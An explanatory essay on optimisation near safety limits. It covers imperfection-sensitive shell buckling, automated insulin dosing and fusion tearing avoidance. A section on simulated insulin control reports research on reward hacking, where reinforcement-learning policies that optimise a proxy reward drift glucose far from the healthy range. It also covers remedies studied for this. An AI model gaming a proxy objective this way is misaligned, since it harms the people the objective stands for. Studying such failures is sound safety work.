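Here P is the load, Pc is the theoretical buckling load, δ is the depth of the buckle and t is the wall thickness. If the coefficient b is positive, the shell can carry more load as the buckle grows, but if b is negative, it can carry less and collapses.

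Now suppose that the shell starts with a flaw of depth d in the shape of the buckle. The forces balance when

(1 − P/Pc)(δ/t) + b(δ/t)³ = (P/Pc)(d/t).

With a negative b, the load reaches a maximum, Ps, as the buckle grows. Setting the rate of change of the load to zero gives Koiter's relation:

(1 − Ps/Pc)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) × √(−b) × (d/t) × (Ps/Pc).

For b = −1, which Budiansky and Hutchinson consider about as severe as the compressed cylinder, a flaw of 1 per cent of the wall thickness lowers the collapse load by 8.3 per cent, and a flaw of 10 per cent lowers it by 31.6 per cent. (The cylinder itself needs a separate analysis because it has many buckling patterns at the same load.) Even for b = −0.01, a flaw of 10 per cent lowers the load by 8.3 per cent.

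For small flaws, the loss is roughly proportional to the flaw's depth to the power 2/3. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) derives the same power law for a simple cantilever. The smallest flaws therefore do the most damage for their size, and a manufacturer has to make flaws nearly three times shallower to halve the loss.

The relation holds only for small flaws. It gives a loss of 75 per cent for a flaw as deep as the wall is thick, but it is no longer reliable at that depth. In experiments on hemispheres with a single dent, reviewed in *Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022), strength fell quickly as the dent deepened, then levelled off at a depth of about one wall thickness.

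### Dents and disturbances

A cylinder with a deeper dent can withstand more compression than one with a shallower dent. Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, simulated cylinders with a single smooth dent of varying depth and width. At one width, when they compressed the cylinders to 54.1 per cent of the shortening at which a perfect cylinder would buckle, those with dents about one wall thickness deep buckled, while those with shallower or deeper dents remained stable. At other widths, a slight change in the dent made the buckling threshold jump because a different kind of instability occurred first.

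An inspector therefore cannot rank dents by depth alone. A designer who wants protection against every dent in an uncertainty set also has to search the whole set, because the worst dent may lie in the middle of the range, whereas the worst coefficients of a linear programme lie at the ends of theirs. High quality does not remove the weak spots either. *A Universal Localized Failure Mechanism for Real Cylindrical Shells* (2024) reports simulations based on measured flaws, in which buckling was confined to a small region even when the flaws were scaled down so far that the shell carried nearly its full theoretical load.

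A knock can also make a shell buckle. A shell below its buckling load recovers from a small knock, but a large enough one makes it buckle. The minimum energy needed to do this is called the energy barrier. *Imperfections and energy barriers in shell buckling* (Hutchinson and Thompson, 2018) examines this barrier together with the effect of flaws. In the single-pattern model above, with a negative b and no flaw, the barrier is proportional to (1 − P/Pc)². Raising the load from 50 to 90 per cent of Pc therefore makes the remaining margin five times smaller and the barrier 25 times smaller.

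In *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells*, Abramian, Virot and colleagues (2020) also treat buckling as the result of disturbances of a certain size. They hope to predict an individual shell's strength without destroying it, a prediction that would otherwise require complete knowledge of the shell's flaws.

### How optimisation makes failures coincide

The plain cylinder is sensitive to flaws even without optimisation, because many of its buckling patterns occur at nearly the same load. Optimisation can create this condition in other structures. If a structure has spare strength against one kind of failure, the designer can move material to strengthen it against another kind that would occur at a lower load. The best design for a perfect structure is often one in which several kinds of buckling occur at the same load, so that several constraints are active at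 once. Koiter and Skaloud warned in 1962 that such designs might be very sensitive to flaws. Thompson made this a general warning about optimisation in 1972 and repeated it with Hunt in *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974).

The standard example is a column that the Dutch engineer van der Neut analysed. It has two flat flanges, held apart by webs that carry none of the load. The whole column can bow sideways, which is overall buckling, or the flanges can ripple, which is local buckling. If a designer makes the column 5 per cent wider and deeper and thins the flanges to keep the weight the same, the load for overall buckling rises by 10 per cent, but the load for local buckling falls by 18 per cent. Making the column smaller, with thicker flanges, has the opposite effect. A perfect column is therefore strongest when the two loads are equal.

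The column is sensitive to flaws because the two kinds of buckling interact. Neither kind is sensitive by itself, as *Mode Interaction in Structures* points out. Once a flange has rippled, it has only about 41 per cent of its original stiffness against further compression, so the column bows more easily. A flange that is slightly wavy from the start loses stiffness before it reaches its buckling load. The table gives collapse loads from a simplified calculation that uses van der Neut's stiffness figure and treats the ripple as a single regular pattern. All three columns weigh the same, and 100 is the load of the best perfect column.

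| Column | No flaw | Ripple of 1% of flange thickness | Ripple of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% smaller, thicker flanges | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Both buckling loads equal | 100 | 91 | 77 |
| 5% larger, thinner flanges | 82 | 79 | 71 |

A ripple of 10 per cent reduces the load that the column with equal buckling loads can carry by 23 per cent, but reduces the smaller column's by only 11 per cent, which makes the smaller column the stronger of the two. Thompson and Lewis found a similar shift in 1972. As Bushnell explains, their results imply that a fairly well-made column should buckle overall at a slightly lower load than its flanges do locally.

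Experiments support this account. Thompson, Tulk and Walker made stiffened panels of epoxy plastic with small, deliberate flaws. The panels were most sensitive to these flaws when their local and overall buckling loads coincided. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels designed with an optimisation program. All five failed with significant interaction between kinds of buckling. The epoxy tests are stronger evidence that coinciding loads matter, because they also included panels whose buckling loads differed.

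An optimiser can also exploit errors in the buckling model. Bushnell describes a cylinder with internal stiffening rings, designed to withstand an outside pressure of 12.55 megapascals at the lowest possible weight. The optimiser used simple formulas that treated each kind of buckling separately, and four buckling constraints were active in its final design. A more accurate analysis put the buckling pressure at 11.35 megapascals, almost 10 per cent below the requirement, even for a perfectly shaped cylinder.

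### When coincidence does little harm

Coincident buckling loads do not necessarily make a bad design. With a 10 per cent ripple, the column with equal loads carries 77, against 80 for the smaller one, so a designer who chose it would lose little. Crawford and Hedgepeth found that the penalty for making the loads coincide was also small for lattice columns and truss-core panels. The main danger is expecting the column to carry 100. A designer who allows for the ripple can still use the usual method.

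When two kinds of buckling coincide, the harm is greater the more one weakens the structure against the other. Koiter and Pignataro found that a stiffened panel running across several supports was less sensitive to imperfections than a panel with a single span, because local buckling no longer made the load act off-centre. Tvergaard and Needleman later calculated that this advantage disappeared when the metal could yield. Bushnell (2011), in *Imperfection Sensitivity*, classes optimised stiffened panels as only moderately sensitive, whereas plain compressed cylinders are highly sensitive.

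Two failure modes can also make a structure sensitive to flaws when only one of them is buckling. Kouhia and colleagues studied a cantilever that could either buckle or yield, and chose its width and the strength of its material to minimise cost. When they added a penalty for sensitivity to flaws, the best design used the weakest material allowed and a thicker cross-section.

### Knockdown factors

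Since the 1930s, engineers have dealt with flaws mainly by multiplying the theoretical buckling load by a knockdown factor, the fraction of that load designers may use. They derived these factors by drawing a line beneath most of the available test results, about 95 per cent of them in one version for compressed cylinders. Almroth, Burns and Pittner compared a related method with tests of more than 250 cylinders and recommended a 99 per cent curve because the 90 per cent curve was not entirely safe.

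A knockdown factor works much like a chance constraint, and is reliable only if new shells resemble the ones engineers tested. NASA successfully used its 1960s factors for the Space Shuttle's boosters and external tank and for the Space Launch System rocket. But many of the old test cylinders were made with outdated processes, so the factors can make a modern shell heavier than necessary. The tests also covered few of the newer designs, such as composite cylinders, so designers had to extrapolate.

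In 2007 NASA began a project to develop better knockdown factors, which included tests of full-scale cylinders. *Test and Analysis of Full-Scale 27.5-Foot-Diameter Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders* (Lovejoy, Hilburger and Gardner) reports on two of these, each 8.4 metres across and built from panels made for the Shuttle's external tank. The first cylinder carried so much more load than predicted that the team stopped the test for safety, lowered the internal pressure and loaded it again until it buckled. The second buckled at 82 per cent of its theoretical load. A computer model that included its measured flaws had predicted 74 per cent, and the old guidelines would have allowed 54 per cent.

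Both predictions were conservative, but two cylinders are too few to show that such models always are. Both tests also included slight internal pressure, which helps a cylinder to resist buckling. *Test and Analysis of a Buckling-Critical Large-Scale Sandwich Composite Cylinder* reports a test of a composite cylinder with a honeycomb core, in which the predicted load was within 1 per cent of the measured one. NASA's 2020 revision keeps the traditional factors and adds a method for deriving new ones from detailed simulations. It says such simulations are usually accurate to about 5 per cent when engineers have measured the flaws, loads and supports carefully. The prediction for the second large cylinder was off by about 10 per cent, so a factor based on simulation still needs an allowance for errors in the model.

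### Designs that tolerate flaws

Stiffeners, which are ribs attached to the wall, make a cylinder buckle in larger waves, so small dents matter less. Budiansky and Hutchinson calculated that ribs on the outside give a higher theoretical load than ribs on the inside, but usually make the cylinder more sensitive to flaws, which can cancel part of the gain. In long enough cylinders, the two arrangements are about equally sensitive, so the gain from outside ribs is dependable. More generally, Bushnell observes that changes which raise the theoretical load without adding material also tend to increase sensitivity.

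A designer can also constrain the sensitivity directly. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, add two constraints on the load a structure can carry just after it buckles. One keeps the slope of the load curve close to zero, so that the structure doesn't collapse more easily in one direction than the other. The other requires positive curvature, so that the load rises as the buckle grows, as it does with a positive b in Koiter's theory. In their computed examples, these constraints made the optimised designs less sensitive to flaws.

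The method needs an accurate curvature, which is easy to get wrong. For a simple column, the correct curvature is a quarter of the buckling load in Ferrari and Sigmund's units, but a common formula for strain gives minus three quarters. An optimiser using that formula would treat a stable column as unstable. A finer computer model does not correct the error, so Ferrari and Sigmund use a different beam model.

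Ning's 2015 thesis, *Imperfection Insensitive Thin Shells*, included flaws in the objective itself. Ning replaced the circular cross-section of a cylinder with a wavy one and searched for the best shape using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones. The algorithm scored each shape by the lowest of its buckling loads with and without flaws, so a shape that was strong only when perfect scored badly. The resulting shells had higher buckling stresses and knockdown factors than any earlier cylinder without stiffeners, and carried more load for their mass than almost all stiffened ones. Ning built a composite shell to one of these designs, measured its flaws and compressed it. The results closely matched the predictions and confirmed that the shell was not sensitive to its flaws.

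## Insulin pumps that dose automatically

An automatic insulin pump calculates a new dose every few minutes for a body whose response to insulin keeps changing, whereas the designer of a shell sets its safety margin once, before anyone loads it. Most pump users have type 1 diabetes, so their bodies make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program works out the dose, and the pump delivers it. Most commercial systems are hybrids, which adjust the dose automatically, but the user must still announce each meal.

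### Why the margin is lopsided

American clinicians measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and the usual target range is 70 to 180. Severely low glucose can cause unconsciousness and death within hours. High glucose mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, although a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin at all can become dangerously ill within a day. Clinical targets therefore allow less time below the range than above it. The goals in *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients* are more than 70 per cent of the time in range, less than 25 per cent above it and less than 4 per cent below it. That allows up to six hours of high glucose a day but only 58 minutes of low glucose.

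Insulin also acts slowly, and a pump can't remove it once it has been delivered. Control-IQ, the dosing program in Tandem's insulin pumps, counts each dose as active for five hours, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes societies. A pump that has given too little insulin can give more, but if it has given too much, the user has to eat something sugary. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) lists this one-sided control among the main difficulties of automatic dosing.

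The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *FY2015 Regulatory Science Research Report* defines a narrow therapeutic index drug as one for which small differences in dose or blood concentration may cause serious treatment failure or severe harm. An older FDA letter cites a numerical rule under which such a drug has a lethal dose less than twice its effective dose, or a lowest toxic blood concentration less than twice its lowest effective one, and requires careful dosing and monitoring. GaBI Online's *What is the meaning of a narrow therapeutic index* explains that the European Medicines Agency requires generic versions of these drugs to fall within 90 to 111 per cent of the original on measures of absorption. Insulin fits the verbal definition well, but no fixed ratio describes its margin, because three units may be right before a meal and dangerous without one.

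### Putting the asymmetry into the objective

Distance from a target is a poor measure of danger. If the target is 100, a reading of 300 is four times as far away as a reading of 50, as *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* points out, yet 50 is usually the more urgent problem. Kovatchev and colleagues developed a risk function that stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. The review *Diabetes Technology* gives the transformation

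f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381],

where G is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is negative below 112.5 and positive above it. The risk is then

r(G) = 10 × f(G)².

For a reading of 70, the logarithm is 4.248, which becomes 4.797 when raised to the power 1.084. Subtracting 5.381 and multiplying by 1.509 gives −0.88, so the risk is 7.8. The table compares the function with a plain squared error.

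| Glucose (mg/dL) | f | Risk | Squared distance from 112.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.50 | 22.5 | 3,906 |
| 70 | −0.88 | 7.8 | 1,806 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 7.7 | 4,556 |
| 400 | 2.39 | 57.0 | 82,656 |

The risk function assigns almost the same risk to both ends of the target range, 70 and 180, whereas squared error makes 180 two and a half times as bad as 70. Squared error also makes 400 about 21 times as bad as 50, while the risk function makes it only two and a half times as bad. An optimiser that minimised squared error would therefore allow many dangerous lows to avoid one very high reading.

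The choice of function changes which glucose level a controller should target. Suppose glucose ends up either 40 above the target or 40 below it, with equal probability. Squared error is smallest for a target of 112.5, which leaves the patient at 72.5 half the time. The average risk is smallest for a target of about 130, which leaves the patient at about 90 or 170. As in the noise example in the first section, uncertainty moves the best target away from the more dangerous side.

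How far it should move is partly a matter of judgement. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* gives a second formula, the Magni risk function, which has the same general shape but different constants. Its risk is zero near 139 mg/dL and about seven times as high at 70 as at 180. It assigns 50 and 400 the same risk. A controller tuned to one function could therefore score poorly on the other.

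Whichever function a designer chooses, averaging the risk can hide severe lows, just as an expected-cost constraint can. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* describes an index that averages Kovatchev's risk over all readings, counting readings of 112.5 or above as zero risk. An index of about 0.8 over 100 readings could come from ten readings of 70 or from three or four of 50.

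Many dosing programs use model predictive control. The controller predicts the effects of several possible dose sequences, picks the one with the lowest cost, gives only its first dose and repeats the calculation at the next step. The cost function in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* is zero for glucose inside a chosen zone and has separate terms for glucose below and above it. The weight on high glucose depends on how fast glucose is changing and how much insulin is still active. This weight is larger when glucose stays high than when it is rising steeply, as it might after a meal.

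*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* uses a simpler penalty:

w₁ × (amount below 70)² + w₂ × (amount above 180)²,

with w₁ larger than w₂, plus terms for large doses and sudden changes in dose. Kovatchev's function makes 50 about as risky as 250. For this penalty to agree, w₁ would have to be about 12 times w₂, because 50 is 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it. Even then, the controller could accept a predicted low if this avoided a bad enough high. The level alone also leaves something out, since a reading of 90 is safer when glucose is steady than when it is falling fast. The clinical risk cost in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore depends on both the level and its rate of change.

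### One control cycle

*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes how Tandem's system sets insulin doses. The pump combines the sensor's glucose reading with its record of recent insulin to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. It then adjusts the basal rate, the slow background flow of insulin that the user and doctor have programmed.

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Action |
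|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increase basal insulin |
| Above 180 | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

For a correction dose, the program calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110, then delivers 60 per cent of it. If it predicts 230 for a user whose glucose falls by 40 for each unit of insulin, the full correction would be 3 units, so the pump gives 1.8, which should bring glucose to 158. The full dose would bring glucose down to 70 if each unit lowered it by 53, a third more than the settings assume. The reduced dose would do so only if each unit lowered it by 89, more than twice the assumed amount. The drawback is that glucose stays somewhat higher when the settings are right.

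The target zone acts as the objective, since the dose depends on how far the prediction lies outside it. The hourly limit on corrections and the rule that stops basal insulin below 70 are constraints. The second works as an override, because it applies however much insulin the user would normally need. The 60 per cent rule builds a safety margin into the dose. During exercise, when glucose is harder to predict, the user can raise the lower edge of the zone to 140.

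Stopping the pump cannot undo a dose already given. If one unit is still active in the user above, glucose will fall by another 40 after delivery stops, unless food or the body's own glucose offsets the fall. The user is therefore the last safeguard. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* describes Control-IQ's customisable alarms and alerts. Another system, DBLG1, suggests a personalised amount of carbohydrate when it predicts a low within 15 minutes. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* notes that DBLG1 allows for this carbohydrate in later doses, whereas Control-IQ does not recognise treatments for low glucose.

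Control-IQ also depends on the user when the sensor fails. After 20 minutes without a signal, it stops adjusting the dose and returns to the programmed rate. This avoids acting on old data, but the pump can no longer stop insulin in response to a predicted low.

### Limiting the insulin still acting

A controller that doses from current glucose alone can cause a low by giving several reasonable doses in a row. Suppose a user is at 190, the target is 110, and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The right correction is 2 units. An hour later, a fifth of the dose has acted, so glucose has fallen to 174 and 1.6 units remain active. A controller that ignored those units would give another 1.6, and glucose would eventually fall to 46.

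Clinicians call this insulin stacking. The usual protection is to estimate the insulin on board (the amount delivered but not yet used) and either subtract it from the next dose or add a constraint that caps the total. In the example, subtracting 1.6 units leaves a second dose of zero.

A fixed cap can be too loose or too tight. A limit of 2 units allows a fall of 80 in this user's glucose, but if exercise doubles the effect of insulin, it allows a fall of 160. After a large meal, the same limit could hold back insulin that the user needs. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) therefore adjusts the cap in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the hours after a meal. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2022) combines a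 predictive controller with a safety layer that adapts to changes in the patient's response, using a model with intervals instead of single values. The protection depends on intervals wide enough to contain the patient's true response, as with the uncertain coefficients of a linear programme.

### Trials with announced meals

Randomised trials show that these systems increase time in range. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials in people with type 1 diabetes. Compared with standard therapy, Control-IQ increased time in range by 11.75 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97), or about 2.8 hours a day. Daytime spent with glucose below 70 mg/dL changed by −0.22 points (−0.50 to 0.06). It is therefore unclear whether Control-IQ reduces daytime lows, but a substantial average increase is unlikely. Most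 of the benefit came from spending less time with high glucose.

A trial in 38 children aged 2 to 14 helps separate the effect of continuous dosing from that of stopping the pump. Each child spent eight weeks on a hybrid system, which was compared with a pump with a sensor and with one that could also suspend insulin before a predicted low. According to *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, preschoolers spent 73 per cent of the time in range on the hybrid system, 6 percentage points more than with suspension alone. Schoolchildren reached 69 per cent, a gain of 14 percentage points. Since both treatments could stop insulin, the extra benefit must have come mainly from adjusting the dose at other times. But only half the schoolchildren met the 70 per cent target.

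The same review describes a trial designed to measure protection from low glucose. In 21 children aged 6 to 12, the DBL4K system reduced time below 70 from 7.06 to 2.04 per cent during the hospital phase, or from about 102 minutes a day to 29. The children had far more room to improve than a group already close to the 4 per cent target, which may explain why the effect was much larger than in the Control-IQ trials.

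Automatic dosing also helps people with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automatic dosing increased time in the target glucose range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

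### Dosing without being told about meals

A meal can raise glucose faster than insulin can lower it. If the user doesn't announce the meal, the pump has to detect it from rising glucose, after the best time to dose has passed. Dosing aggressively at that point risks low glucose later, especially if food didn't cause the rise.

One solution is to make the extra dose depend on how likely a meal seems. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a system that fits a curve to recent glucose readings and uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model learned from data, to estimate the probability of a disturbance such as a meal. When the probability is high, the system gives an early dose scaled to that probability and the user's total daily insulin. The learned model is used only for this early dose, and a conventional predictive controller handles the rest of the dosing.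 Other versions of the controller predict the uncertainty in future glucose as well as its average, or use past behaviour to anticipate meals.

Small trials suggest that current systems can avoid lows without meal announcements, though glucose can stay high for hours after meals. In a 2025 study, *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 18 adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal without the usual dose while a commercial system, CamAPS FX, controlled their insulin. Over eight hours, the 17 included in the analysis spent 39.9 per cent of the time in range with standard insulin and 49.3 per cent with a faster one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Lows were rare with both insulins, so glucose outside the range was mostly high, which is less urgent than low.

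*Fully closed-loop systems* reports better results from an open-source program at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents spent three days in each of three modes, entering exact carbohydrates, a rough description of the meal or nothing at all. Average time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 per cent in every mode. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05 per cent with exact entry and zero in the other two. These results are encouraging, but the mode with nothing entered was tested for only 48 person-days, under supervision. If each user had a severe low once in ten years, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one in that time.

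Controllers may also differ in how they respond to unannounced meals. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 people aged 11 to 18 ate small breakfasts with and without announcing them to the pump. After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose less over two hours with Medtronic's MiniMed 780G than with Tandem's pump, and both controllers brought it back to its starting level. The participants seem to have used their own pumps, so differences between users and their settings could explain some of this result.

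The Cambridge group tested fully automatic dosing for longer in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes how each participant spent 20 days on the automatic system and 20 on conventional treatment, in random order. Time in range was 52.8 per cent with the system and 37.7 per cent without it. The typical time below 70 was 0.1 per cent with the system and 0.2 per cent without it. One severe low occurred during the automatic period, but the algorithm was not running at the time. One event in about 17 months of combined use is too little to show whether the system makes severe lows more or less common.

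### Faults that stop the insulin

Pumps can also cause harm by stopping when they should not. In November 2026, FDA gave its most serious recall classification to a fault in certain Tandem Mobi pumps, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin line, sound an alarm and suspend delivery until the user responded. By October 28, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. A separate software fault in the Mobi could stop delivery and cut the pump's connection to the glucose sensor. That fault affected more than 17,700 devices, with four reports of serious injury and no deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*.

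Both faults raise glucose, moving it away from the low levels that can kill within hours, so a brief interruption in insulin is much safer than an accidental overdose. But stopping insulin is safe only for as long as the user can do without it, and false alarms are most dangerous when the user is asleep or has learned to ignore them. Designers therefore have to limit how often a safeguard acts when it shouldn't, as well as how often it fails to act when it should.

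### Simulated patients and the wrong reward

The objectives so far have at least been measures of health. In simulation, researchers can give a controller a badly chosen objective and see what it learns, without risk to a patient. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward, which is its objective. They call the resulting rule for choosing doses a policy.

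Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes based on an FDA-approved one. Every five minutes, the program received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and set a new dose. The proxy reward was low health risk, measured with Kovatchev's function. The true reward was a low combined cost of insulin and hospital visits for a patient who could not easily afford treatment.

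Larger neural networks gave better treatment by the medical measure, reducing the risk of lows further than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger model's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The cost rose gradually with model size, without the sudden change in behaviour that they saw in some other tasks. The proxy conflicts with what some patients want, but this is not an example of optimisation pushing a patient past a safe limit.

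*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin and a true reward that measured the patient's health. The reference distribution came from a policy trained to imitate a conventional controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. Under that policy, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so the proxy would have looked reasonable to someone who checked it against normal behaviour. The table shows the median true reward across five runs, in thousands; values closer to zero are better.

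| Method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Optimise the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for reaching different situations | −47.6 |
| Optimise the true reward | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the health score more than eight times as bad as under the reference policy. Penalising changes in the doses prevented this but did not improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes any single dose, but the pump chooses a dose 288 times a day, and the small reductions together can move glucose far outside the healthy range.

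The more successful method penalises changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The training objective is

average proxy reward − λ√χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term χ² is the average, over the situations the new policy visits, of the new frequency divided by the reference frequency, minus 1. If the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time at some very high glucose level and the new policy spends 10 per cent there, that level alone adds about 10 to χ². It would add less than 0.5 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that developers usually use when training language models, because that measure takes the logarithm of the ratio.

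This penalty recovered about 86 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved over the reference policy. The result depended on the penalty's strength, λ, and only three of the seven values that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the reference policy. The weakest penalty gave −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. The table shows each method at the setting with the best true reward, which a designer who had only the proxy could not identify.

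In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this objection and propose training against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This is a robust solution in which the reward itself is the uncertain data. Across their tasks, including glucose control, the method gave better worst-case results than the occupancy penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. The designer still has to choose the correlation. For glucose control, Liu, Sun and Zheng chose 0.9 by comparing worst-case results for several values. The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches, because its behaviour gives no information about the reward elsewhere.

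Another remedy is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that first trains a policy on the designer's reward. A judge then compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method learns a correction from the judge's preferences. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated, and the cycle repeats. On the benchmark tasks from Pan and colleagues, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A statistical model based on the true reward supplied the preferences in these experiments, so they do not test how well clinicians could judge.

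## Fusion plasma and drone tuning: running near a limit that must be learned

The designers of an insulin pump know which glucose levels are dangerous, even if they cannot predict exactly how a patient will respond to a dose, but the operators of a fusion experiment do not know in advance the pressure at which their plasma will become unstable. That pressure changes from moment to moment, so they have to estimate it while the machine is running. Engineers who tune a drone's controller face a simpler version of the problem, because they have to fly the drone to find out whether a setting is stable, and a bad setting can wreck it. In both fusion and drone tuning, the optimiser must learn the safe limit from data, and it may cross that limit while collecting the data.

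### Why higher pressure brings instability

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power. The magnetic field lines form nested surfaces that keep the heat in. A tearing instability breaks one of these surfaces, and the field lines rejoin into separate loops called magnetic islands. Higher pressure makes this more likely because it drives an electric current within the plasma, and a disturbance in that current can start an island growing.

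Islands let heat escape and can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes tearing as the leading cause of disruptions. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, and its planned operating conditions are prone to them. The surface most likely to tear lies close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly, so an island can easily lock to the wall and cause a disruption.

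Reducing the pressure can also trigger tearing, because stability depends partly on how temperature, density and current vary between the centre of the plasma and its edge. Large simulations can calculate tearing stability, but they take far too long to guide a running experiment.

### A predicted risk and a threshold

Seo and colleagues worked on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. A discharge is a single run of the machine and lasts several seconds. The team first labelled each moment in records of past discharges as stable or tearing, then trained a neural network on those records. The network takes the plasma's current state and a proposed control setting, and predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later and a score between 0 and 1 called tearability. A score near 1 means tearing is likely, so tearability is a proxy for harm.

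They then trained a second network, the controller, by reinforcement learning. It reads five profiles of the plasma, including density and temperature, at 33 points each. It sets the total power of the beams that heat the plasma and the triangularity of the plasma's cross-section, which describes how closely it resembles a letter D. Its reward is

β_N if T < k, and k − T otherwise,

where β_N is the predicted pressure on a normalised scale, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold that the designers choose.

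Suppose k is 0.5 and the predicted pressure is 2.3. A predicted tearability of 0.49 then scores 2.3, while 0.51 scores −0.01. Because β_N is always positive, any setting predicted to stay below the threshold scores higher than any predicted to exceed it. The threshold therefore acts as a constraint on each prediction, unlike an ordinary penalty, which a high enough pressure could outweigh.

Below the threshold k, the controller gets no extra reward for reducing tearability further. If more pressure brings more risk, the best setting lies just under k. The safety margin then depends on how closely tearability tracks the actual risk. Seo and colleagues found that a 10 per cent error in measured electron temperature changed tearability by about 10 per cent on average, and the same error in density changed it by about 20 per cent. So with a correct density reading, an estimate of 0.45 could become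 0.54, which is over the threshold.

The controller was trained on the first network's predictions rather than on the real plasma. The algorithm drew a plasma state at random from past experiments, the controller chose a setting, and the network predicted the result. If the network underestimated the risk of a setting in some state, training would steer the controller towards that setting, as the optimiser's curse describes. Only an experiment on the real plasma could show whether this had happened.

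### The DIII-D discharges

Seo and colleagues ran the experiments under conditions similar to ITER's, holding the other controls fixed. They describe two comparison discharges under conventional control and four under the trained controller.

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
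| 193277 | Trained with k = 0.2 | Tearability below 0.2 until 5 s, large instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
| 193280 | Trained with k = 0.5 | Stable to the end of the planned steady phase |
| 193281 | Trained with k = 0.7 | Stable to the end, with tearability around 0.7 after 3.5 s |
| 193282 | Trained controller, with 1.8 MW of extra heating | Separate failure of current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

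The controller with a threshold of 0.5 achieved more pressure over time than the stable comparison run and avoided the tearing that ended the other comparison run. A conference paper by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, reports that the controller also sustained the pressure with less beam power than the reference.

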